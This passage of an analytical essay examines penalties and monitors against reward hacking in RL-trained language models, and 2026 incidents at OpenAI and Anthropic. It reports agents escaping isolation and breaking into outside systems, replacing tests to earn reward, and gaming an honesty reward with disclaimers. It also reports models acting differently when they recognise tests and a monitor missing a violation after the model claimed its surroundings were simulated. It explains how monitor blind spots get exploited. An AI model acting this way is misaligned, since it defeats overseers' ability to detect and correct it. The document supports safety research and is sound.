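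The paper calls the rule engine decisive on every seed, but its results contradict this. The standard deviation of the violation rate across the three runs was 0.44, larger than the average, so at least one run must have had roughly 0.9 violations per episode, about as many as the runs with the judge. One perfect run and two complete failures would produce the success rate of 0.33 and its standard deviation of 0.47. Three runs this uneven can't establish that the judge's few false alarms caused its failure.

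### Violations on TerminalBench

The strongest result on realistic tasks comes from TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents do system administration and other work by typing commands. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B with five random seeds per condition.

| Average over five seeds | Outcome reward only | With penalties and credits |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | .122 | .097 |
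| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

Violations fell by 82% while productive actions increased, so inaction does not explain the fall. The first agent committed nearly one violation per productive action, compared with about one per twenty for the second. Some of the increase in productive actions may reflect the credits, as Li and Shi acknowledge for software repair, where the agent received credits directly for running tests and editing files.

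Li and Shi describe task success as equal, but their figures don't establish that the penalty left performance unchanged. The success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower, a fifth of the original rate. Even if each average came from 500 independent episodes, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between a gain of about 1 point and a loss of about 6, which would be half of all successes. An agent that fails nearly nine times in ten also has little performance to lose. If a rule made the last stage of a task harder, most episodes would never get far enough for the effect to appear. They list the low success rate as a limitation and say the method still needs testing on a more capable model.

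### The cost where agents can do the task

The controlled tasks give better evidence because agents can learn to complete them. In the four-stage version of the file-handling task, the untrained model succeeded about 8% of the time. An agent trained on outcomes alone stayed near that level until late in training, while an agent that also received penalties and credits improved from the start. One reason is that the first agent learned nothing from 65% of its updates, compared with 8% for the second. Both eventually learned the task, so the penalties and credits sped up training without lowering the final success rate.

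However, these rules describe good ways of doing the task. An agent that reads a file before overwriting it is more likely to write the right thing, so following the rules lowers the outcome reward little and may even raise it. The airline simulation is a harder test. The rules there prohibited, for example, modifying a basic-economy booking or charging a payment method missing from the customer's profile. Over 20 rounds, the training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone, and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the rules added. The agent trained with the rules came close to the other agent's peak in its best rounds but did worse on average. Li and Shi explain that the rules establish which changes are valid, while the remaining difficulty is working out which valid change the customer wants.

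How much a penalty reduces performance thus seems to depend on how closely its rules match the steps the task requires. The file-handling results probably give too favourable a picture for phone calls, where a violation can make the outcome look better.

### Do action penalties discourage exploration?

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty for unproductive actions in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They subtracted a small amount from the reward whenever an action led to an observation the agent had already made in the same episode. Repeating an observation breaks no safety rule, but the experiment shows how a penalty on single actions affects exploration. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. The copies differed only in the penalty, which was 1/40 of the reward for success.

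| After 100 training steps | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in new scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Different locations visited per episode | 4.68 | 6.17 |
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 |

The last three rows are for familiar scenes. The penalised agent explored more widely, and its success rate became higher only after that. Each condition had a single training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Invalid actions were much rarer in fully trained agents. Over 128 episodes in familiar scenes, not counting the first invalid action in each episode, an agent trained with the penalty made 23 and one trained with GiGPO and no penalty made 26.

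This penalty avoids the inaction trap because an agent that does nothing useful keeps seeing the same thing and is penalized at every step. It also does not punish the first invalid action in an episode, since the error message is new. The agent can therefore try something uncertain once without losing reward. A designer could not allow this for an action that does serious damage the first time.

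A penalty of 1/100 of the success reward had no effect, and a penalty of 1/10 destabilised training. Early in training, the unpenalised agent repeated an observation about 33 times per episode. At 1/10, that many repeats would subtract 3.3 times the success reward, so even a successful episode would have a negative total. At 1/40, they would subtract about 0.8 times the reward, and a successful episode would still have a positive total.

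Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, found a similar pattern when they discouraged unnecessary use of search engines and code interpreters. A moderate penalty improved accuracy, while a very large one could reduce it. Their penalty is weaker on questions that the model usually gets wrong, where it may need to explore. For example, if a correct answer used two more tool calls than the correct attempt with the fewest calls, it keeps 35% of its reward when 12 of 16 attempts were correct, but 89% when only two were. On one set of questions that require several searches, removing the penalty raised the average number of tool calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered the accuracy score from 54.1 to 51.2.

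The formula multiplies the reward, which causes the same problem as in Byrd's reranking. A badly formatted answer gets a reward of −1, and multiplying by 0.35 raises it to −0.35, so extra tool calls reduce the penalty for bad formatting.

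## A coding model penalised by an imperfect monitor

Li and Shi's rule engine, like Shen's request counter, flags every breach of its rules. For many violations, the only available monitors make mistakes, as did the detector that guided Byrd's trading agent. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a coding model against imperfect monitors. They also kept an exact count of the violations, which Byrd did not have, so they could tell whether the model committed fewer violations or was only caught less often.

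### The coding task and its loophole

The model, Qwen3-4B, writes Python programs to solve 992 problems of medium or high difficulty. It earns a reward of 0.5 if the program compiles and another 3.0 if the program passes every test. A flaw in the scoring lets the program replace the tests with its own. An answer that passes only the replacement tests earns the full 3.5 without solving the problem, and counts as a violation.

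The model discovers this flaw by itself. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which had three runs per condition. Before training, the model replaced the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Without a monitor, violations became the norm in every run, usually within 80 to 100 training steps.

The 2026 study used GRPO with 16 attempts at each problem and ran every experiment ten times. The coding runs normally lasted 400 steps. Wong and colleagues classed a run as "hacked" if violations outnumbered correct answers, or if the share of correct answers fell below half the untrained model's share. They measured performance on separate problems with the loophole closed.

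The researchers used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing an answer. A judge is another language model that reads the finished answer. They trained the probe on unrelated examples of deception and gave the judge, Qwen3 235B, a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. They subtracted 3.0 from the reward for each flagged answer.

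In most runs, the model still hacked despite the penalty. Training against the judge left performance slightly above the untrained model's, and training against the probe left it slightly below. A model trained without the loophole did much better than either.

### Random errors and the break-even accuracy

Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors to separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of its particular weaknesses. They flipped some of the exact labels, producing monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. For such a monitor, the detection rate d equals the accuracy, and the false-positive rate f is one minus the accuracy.

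When violations began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average before penalties, and the violation gain G was 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95. With the 90% monitor, a violation earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25. (Wong and colleagues describe the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but 1.25 comes out only if they fall on failed honest attempts too, as random errors would.)

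| Accuracy of the monitor | Average reward for violating | Average reward for trying honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.025 | 1.025 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The break-even accuracy is 82.5%. At 50%, the monitor flags honest attempts as often as violations, so no penalty would deter the model.

The results followed the same order, with more accurate simulated monitors leading to less hacking and better performance after training. On these figures, the 70% monitor should have failed, but it suppressed hacking at least as well as the real probe and judge. The averages alone therefore don't determine a run's outcome, perhaps because the model starts with almost no violations and has to find enough unflagged ones by chance for training to reinforce them.

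A monitor above the break-even point can also fail. In *Steering RL Training*, one of the three runs with the 90% monitor ended with a high rate of violations. The averages in the table mix easy and hard problems, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. On a problem that the model can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, which false alarms reduce to an average of 0.2, while a violation still earns 0.8 on average, so training favours the violation. *Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4.0, which would reduce the average reward for violating to −0.1, but warns that wrongly flagged honest answers would also lose more.

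### Why realistic monitors did worse

Part of the explanation is that accuracy is the wrong measure. The condition for compliance depends on d − f, which can differ between monitors with similar accuracy. The next table gives the rates Wong and colleagues measured on stored answers before training. With a penalty of 3.0, the last column would have to exceed 1.95 to meet the condition.

| Monitor | Accuracy | d | f | 3.0 × (d − f) |
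|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2.40 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.91 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.24 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.20 |

The judge is more than 82.5% accurate, yet its penalty is slightly smaller than the gain. It rarely flags honest answers, which raises its accuracy, but it misses a third of the violations.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated 70% monitor has the lowest figure in the last column and did no worse than the judge. After the measurement, training often produced violations that the monitor missed, which explains the rest.

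If a monitor misses 30% of violations at random, every violation has the same 70% chance of being flagged, so the model cannot learn to evade the monitor by choosing one kind of violation over another. If the monitor misses one kind more often than others, training favours that kind, as with the warehouse robot's second shortcut. The average detection rate then falls even though the monitor has not changed.

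*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested the distinction directly by adding errors to the scoring of arithmetic problems. When the scoring rejected correct answers according to a fixed pattern (false alarms, in the terms used here), the effect resembled that of random noise. When it accepted wrong answers according to a fixed pattern (missed violations), the results ranged from a plateau below the achievable performance to a complete collapse.

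Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They find that random scoring errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or a collapse, even if they are rare at the start. For random errors, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to d − f, the same quantity as in the condition for compliance.

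Measurements made before training are a poor guide to how well a judge will work during training. GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, had nearly the same rates as Qwen3 235B on the stored answers, with d at 67% and f at 4%. After training, the model solved 19.4% of the test problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, compared with roughly 12% before training. Letting the judges reason before they answered helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

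Adding another judge to check the first may not give an independent count. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training had dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which Wong and colleagues had not used in training, had dropped by 30% to 34%. Using several detectors together, as Byrd advises, helps less if they share weaknesses.

A probe trained on examples of this violation did much better. Wong and colleagues collected the examples from three unmonitored runs in which the model had hacked. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, the model did not hack in any of them, and the probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs. But these runs used an easier set of problems, which reduces hacking by itself. The method also requires developers to let the violation happen first and to recognise it.

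### Heavier penalties and lower thresholds

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 1.5, 3.0 and 6.0. At a solve rate of 35%, a penalty of 1.5 could not deter the model even with a perfect monitor, because it is smaller than the gain of 1.95. With the probe's original rates, the penalty would have to exceed 4.7, so only 6.0 should work. The results are consistent with this, as the lightest penalty did not reduce hacking and heavier ones suppressed it more effectively.

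Designers can also lower the monitor's threshold to catch more violations at the cost of more false alarms. The probe's three settings had these rates on stored answers:

| Threshold | d | f | Penalty needed for a gain of 1.95 | Average loss of an honest attempt at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13% | 0.8% | 16.0 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 | 0.29 |
| Low | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 | 1.19 |

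The high threshold failed in the same way as the lightest penalty. Lower thresholds suppressed more hacking, although the lowest one made the probe less accurate overall (70% against 76% for the middle setting). Wong and colleagues therefore recommend accepting many false alarms to miss few violations. When alarms carry a penalty, however, false alarms reduce the reward for honest work. At the low threshold, an honest attempt loses more than three quarters of its average reward of 1.55 (last column).

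False alarms can also damage the monitor. One run with a low threshold had no violations, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored violations, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. Judged only by the model's answers, the run would have seemed a complete success, but the monitor would have missed about half of any later violations.

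The form of the penalty also matters. A graded penalty is proportional to the monitor's score, so nearly every answer loses some reward, whereas a fixed penalty applies only above a threshold. In 40% of runs with the heaviest graded penalty, which deducted up to 6.0, the model stopped solving the problems and returned only incorrect answers, some of them empty.

This is Li and Shi's inaction trap in a different setting. The average deduction was close to the 3.0 reward for a correct solution, so the model had little reason to look for one. Wong and colleagues sensibly count these runs as hacked, because the penalty would appear to work perfectly on a chart of test replacements. Such collapses were rare under other conditions, occurring in 12 of the project's 670 runs. Wong and colleagues attribute two of the 12 to a different reward for partial solutions.

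### Dropping flagged attempts

When the monitor flags an attempt, screening excludes it from both the group average and the update instead of deducting from its reward. A false alarm therefore wastes an honest attempt but does not train the model against it.

But screening gives the model no reason to avoid violations either. Suppose a group contains 12 failed honest attempts and four violations, and the monitor flags three of the four violations. The next table adds up the four violations' distances from the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

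| Treatment of flagged attempts | Combined score of the four violations |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 3.0 | +2.3 |
| Penalty of 6.0 | −4.5 |
| Screening | +2.8 |

The violation the monitor missed keeps its full reward of 3.5 in each case. A large enough penalty on the other three violations outweighs that reward, but screening has no equivalent of a larger penalty.

Even perfect detection did not make screening reliable. Wong and colleagues screened with the exact labels, which removed every violation from training, but the model still hacked in four of ten runs. This happened because an answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem did not count as a violation. Such answers stayed in training and earned the full reward, which reinforced a habit of replacing the tests that carried over to problems the model could not solve. A penalty for violations would have given the model some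 reason to avoid the habit. Wong and colleagues' remedy was to screen with a low threshold, which also removes many attempts that come close to a violation.

Screening performs modestly better than penalties. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties from an equally accurate monitor (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). However, four screened runs reached a violation rate above 20%, compared with one penalised run. By the end of one of those four, the monitor was discarding more than half of all attempts, so the few violations it missed had an outsized influence on each update.

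In the larger study, screening also kept the probe's readings stable during training, whereas penalties did not. Some of the screened runs still hacked, and screening brought no benefit with judges.

### Easier problems

The untrained model solved 20% of the problem set used for all the coding results so far, except those with the specially trained probe. Wong and colleagues also built two easier sets of the same size. When the penalty equals the reward for a correct solution, as it does here, the break-even accuracy of a monitor with random errors is 1 − p/2, where p is the share of problems that the model solves honestly.

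| Problem set | Solved before training | Violation gain | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 2.40 | 90% |
| Medium | 38% | 1.86 | 81% |
| Easy | 49% | 1.53 | 75.5% |

Easier problems thus make a given monitor more effective. Without a monitor, they also reduced the share of runs that hacked, from 100% on the hard set to 60% on the easy set. The gain, G, is still positive for unmonitored runs on the easy set, so violating is still the most rewarding behaviour, and something other than G must explain why some runs stayed honest.

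GRPO's scoring may explain this. In a group of 16 attempts, a violation scores about 3.9 if all the others fail, 1.7 if three of them succeed and 1.0 if seven do. The first violations therefore receive less reinforcement on easier problems, and each honest solution in the group receives as much as a violation. Wong and colleagues likewise suggest that correct answers counteract the violation. A model that becomes good at the task early has less to gain from the loophole when it finds it.

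With ten runs per set, the difference between 100% and 60% is only suggestive. If difficulty had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 9% of the time. There is stronger evidence that hacking began later on the easy set, by about 70 steps (p < 0.001). Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the remaining runs to 800 steps to see whether they would eventually hack, and found almost no change. Models trained on the easy set also solved more of the test problems, by about four percentage points, even among the runs that hacked.

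Developers can't always choose easier problems, since they often train a model precisely on what it can't yet do.

### Medical advice and invented biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied their findings to two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening.

In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions. Each question suggests a diagnosis, and half of these diagnoses are wrong. An answer that agrees with a physician's earns a reward of 1.0. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5 and counts as a violation. The correct answer always earns more, so agreeing with a wrong diagnosis increases the reward only when the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly.

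The original probe did not reduce violations. The improved probe reduced them by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and performance fell by 1.2 points. The original judge helped somewhat, and the improved judge reduced violations by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. With either improved monitor, violations fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

The improved probe achieved this despite being a poor detector. On stored answers, it flagged 75% of violations but also 48% of compliant answers. Used as a penalty, it would have punished the model for many compliant answers. Used for screening, it removed about half of the model's useful training examples, but the model still learned nearly as well.

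In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person and earns points for the number of facts, the share of them that are true, and the quality of the writing. The loophole is that the number of facts counts double, which leads the model to invent them. An answer counts as a violation if it scores above 0.70 for detail and below 0.20 for truth.

| Model | Detail | Truth | Quality |
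|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge eliminated violations, a reduction of 86.2 percentage points, while the original judge had no effect. Both the lower threshold and the more capable judge were necessary. The improved probe reduced violations by only nine percentage points. It had detected 68% of violations in stored answers but detected about 30% of those that emerged during training.

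Performance is harder to assess here, because Wong and colleagues measure it as the sum of the three scores, less a deduction for overly simple writing. The improved judge lowered this measure from 1.46 to 1.25, but the model that scored 1.46 gets nearly nine in ten facts wrong, and few readers would prefer its biographies. The model trained without the loophole is a better standard. Its three scores add up to 1.40, against 1.27 with the improved judge, and most of the difference is in the truth score. The improved judge prevented the extreme cases, but the model trained with it was still less accurate than it could have been.

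### Whether a monitor can remove violations at no cost

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. The medical judge came close. It reduced violations to the level seen in training without the loophole, with no measured loss in performance, but some violations remained because the model sometimes agreed with wrong diagnoses before any training. The conclusion holds more clearly for biographies, where the loss in truthfulness was substantial.

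Earlier accounts of the project were more optimistic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which covered only the coding and medical tasks, reported that the best methods matched the performance of training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. A conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in the medical and biography tasks. The full 2026 text claims only that some of the methods returned hacking to its levels before training. The more cautious version seems right to me, given the figures above and the improved probe's failure on biographies.

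This conclusion applies only to the methods Wong and colleagues tried, and other approaches may do better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that uses no monitor. The method penalises the model for changing how it predicts the text of the task description, and leaves its answers unrestricted. On three tasks where ordinary training led to violation rates of up to 100%, the rate stayed below 3% with this method, and the model solved at least as many problems as it did with ordinary training. Nobody has reported a direct comparison with the improved judges.

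All of the results in Wong and colleagues' study come from one model with 4 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. They expect that larger models might behave in more sophisticated ways during training, and that probes for them might be harder to train. The loopholes were also known in advance and easy to label exactly. The researchers set thresholds for the judges and the improved probes using stored examples of the violations they wanted to catch. A developer who does not know which loopholes the model will find would not have these examples.

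## Reinforcement-learning runs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Wong and colleagues knew about their model's loophole in advance and could count every use of it. In 2026, however, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside systems through gaps their developers had not noticed. Both companies paused some of their reinforcement learning and tightened the limits on what agents could access while exploring.

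### Violations found weeks or months later

The pauses in the summer followed incidents in evaluations, where developers test a model without training it. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had noticed agents going online without permission about a month before June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

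Anthropic took longer to find some of its own incidents. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, and found no other case as severe. It began that search by looking for signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed violations that stayed inside its own systems.

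Delays in detection would weaken a penalty in a training run. If the monitor flags a violation only after the update, the update has already reinforced it at full reward. Staff also have to act on the flags. If a monitor flags 90% of violations in time and staff stop half of the flagged runs, they stop only 45% of violations.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release.

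OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. Because of this evidence and the breach, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a large reinforcement-learning run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

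The new controls isolate any program that a model writes and separate the riskier work from the internet so that one failure should not let an agent out. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. When these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

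OpenAI replayed the records of the July breach through the new monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The test favoured the monitoring because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. It also measured only detection, not whether anyone would act on an alert. In June, a person had seen an alert and let the evaluation continue.

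### The training run of September 20

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the next incident, which happened during training. The agent's task was to search a stored copy of the web for information about a person who had published a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

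The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the half hour that the August rule allows for the most serious alerts.

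In its safety case for the run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The isolation failed, and monitoring detected the access but did not stop the model's questions from leaving the company's network.

A penalty did not prevent the violation either. OpenAI wrote that "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour", but the statement doesn't give the size of the penalty or the number of times agents had incurred it. The violation shows that an agent in a large commercial run can still try an action that the reward counts against it, much as the penalised Atari agents did, though a single case can't show whether the penalty had made such behaviour rarer. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model, which suggests that it did not trust further training with the same penalty to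 solve the problem.

After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on September 20, before OpenAI decided on the wider pause, so most of the affected work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

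During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped isolation, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI reports finding no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found a more serious flaw in the monitoring. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, and the detection rate for those actions would have been zero. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

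### Anthropic's paused and repaired environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

For its evaluations, Anthropic had built a classifier that recognises attempts to escape the test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The training version differs because Anthropic did not want to give the model an incentive to evade it. If the agent also loses its reward when a task ends early, the block works as a penalty, and training favours the attempts that the classifier misses, as happened with Wong and colleagues' monitors. A developer could leave blocked attempts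 out of the update, although screening was not fully reliable in their experiments either.

Anthropic had intervened twice that year before it knew of the evaluation incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was earning a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a copy saved before these habits appeared and changed the training environments that had produced them.

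In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated each one only after repairing it. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer.

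Fixing an environment reduces the violation gain G, which helps even when the monitor misses violations. Anthropic found that environments that allow cheating, or that can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. An impossible task is an extreme case of the hard problems in *hacktrace*, because only cheating can earn a reward there.

To see what happens without such repairs, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments with exploitable rewards. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports the view that habits learned from exploiting rewards can spread to more dangerous actions. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary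 training, where a smaller share of the environments are flawed.

### Isolation and staged access

Isolation doesn't require anyone to recognise a violation. The agent can still try a forbidden action, but the attempt should not affect anything outside its environment. Isolation also makes most mistakes reversible, because developers can delete the environment and restore an earlier copy of the model. They can't reliably recall a message sent to an outside service, so cutting off internet access prevents many irreversible actions without anyone having to list them.

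OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) states that the company considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. A model gains wider access in three stages and must pass a safety review before each move.

| Stage | What the model may do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Train and run tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring, because its behaviour is still uncertain |
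| Internal deployment | Practical work for OpenAI employees | More reliance on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls, with monitoring whenever it uses tools |
| External deployment | Work for people and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

Staged deployment lets developers observe a model while its mistakes can do only limited damage. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways earlier evaluations had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, added tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

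The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and took actions without asking permission. The September pause involved other models. OpenAI hoped to put Astra's base model through further reinforcement learning.

On September 29, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making a safety case before and during training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes how the guidelines combine penalties with restrictions:

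- Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, and adjust the scoring so that attempts to exploit an environment lose reward.
- They should use partly trained versions of the model to look for gaps in its isolation.
- Monitors should miss as few violations as possible and pause a run automatically when they raise a serious alert.
- Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.

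The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour developers did not expect. In the September incident, for example, the agent got through a barrier that the safety argument for the run depended on.

### What the companies have measured

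OpenAI lost about 25 days to its two-week pause and the September pause, although the pauses covered different work and the largest run was on hold for longer. It also lost whatever it had spent on the model it abandoned. Anthropic lost three days of training in February, plus several weeks in the environments it paused in the summer.

OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring requires computing equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. A fixed computing budget for both would therefore allow about 17% fewer attempts than without monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face breach at $4 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of the pause. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cited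 a competitive disadvantage when it called for common standards in November.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported another delay on December 1. Anthropic had told TechCrunch that it was postponing the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. This account excludes that delay because the company described the decision as independent of any safety incident, and because a model in pretraining learns to predict text and does not explore by acting.

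In their August posts, OpenAI and Anthropic did not estimate how much the restrictions reduced capability or state the size of the penalties for out-of-scope actions. To measure the reduction, a company would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the restrictions. Training an unrestricted copy of a leading model would recreate the danger, but a smaller model with simulated tools might give a useful estimate.

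Both companies have published violation rates from simulations. OpenAI gave its models very hard cybersecurity tasks and left the surrounding systems open as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks. In Anthropic's replication of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The models differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a penalty or a restriction. Anthropic suspects that better training environments explain part of its improvement. It found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour made models less likely to misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing a task.

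The simulations may also misrepresent how a model behaves elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may comply only because it is being tested, like the agent in the Absent Supervisor maze. Simulations can also overstate harmful behaviour. In the replication, Anthropic's two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true there but false in the original incidents. Mythos 5 had made the same claim while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic later ran new monitors that read a model's reasoning over the record of that incident, the monitors treated the claim as true and missed the violation.
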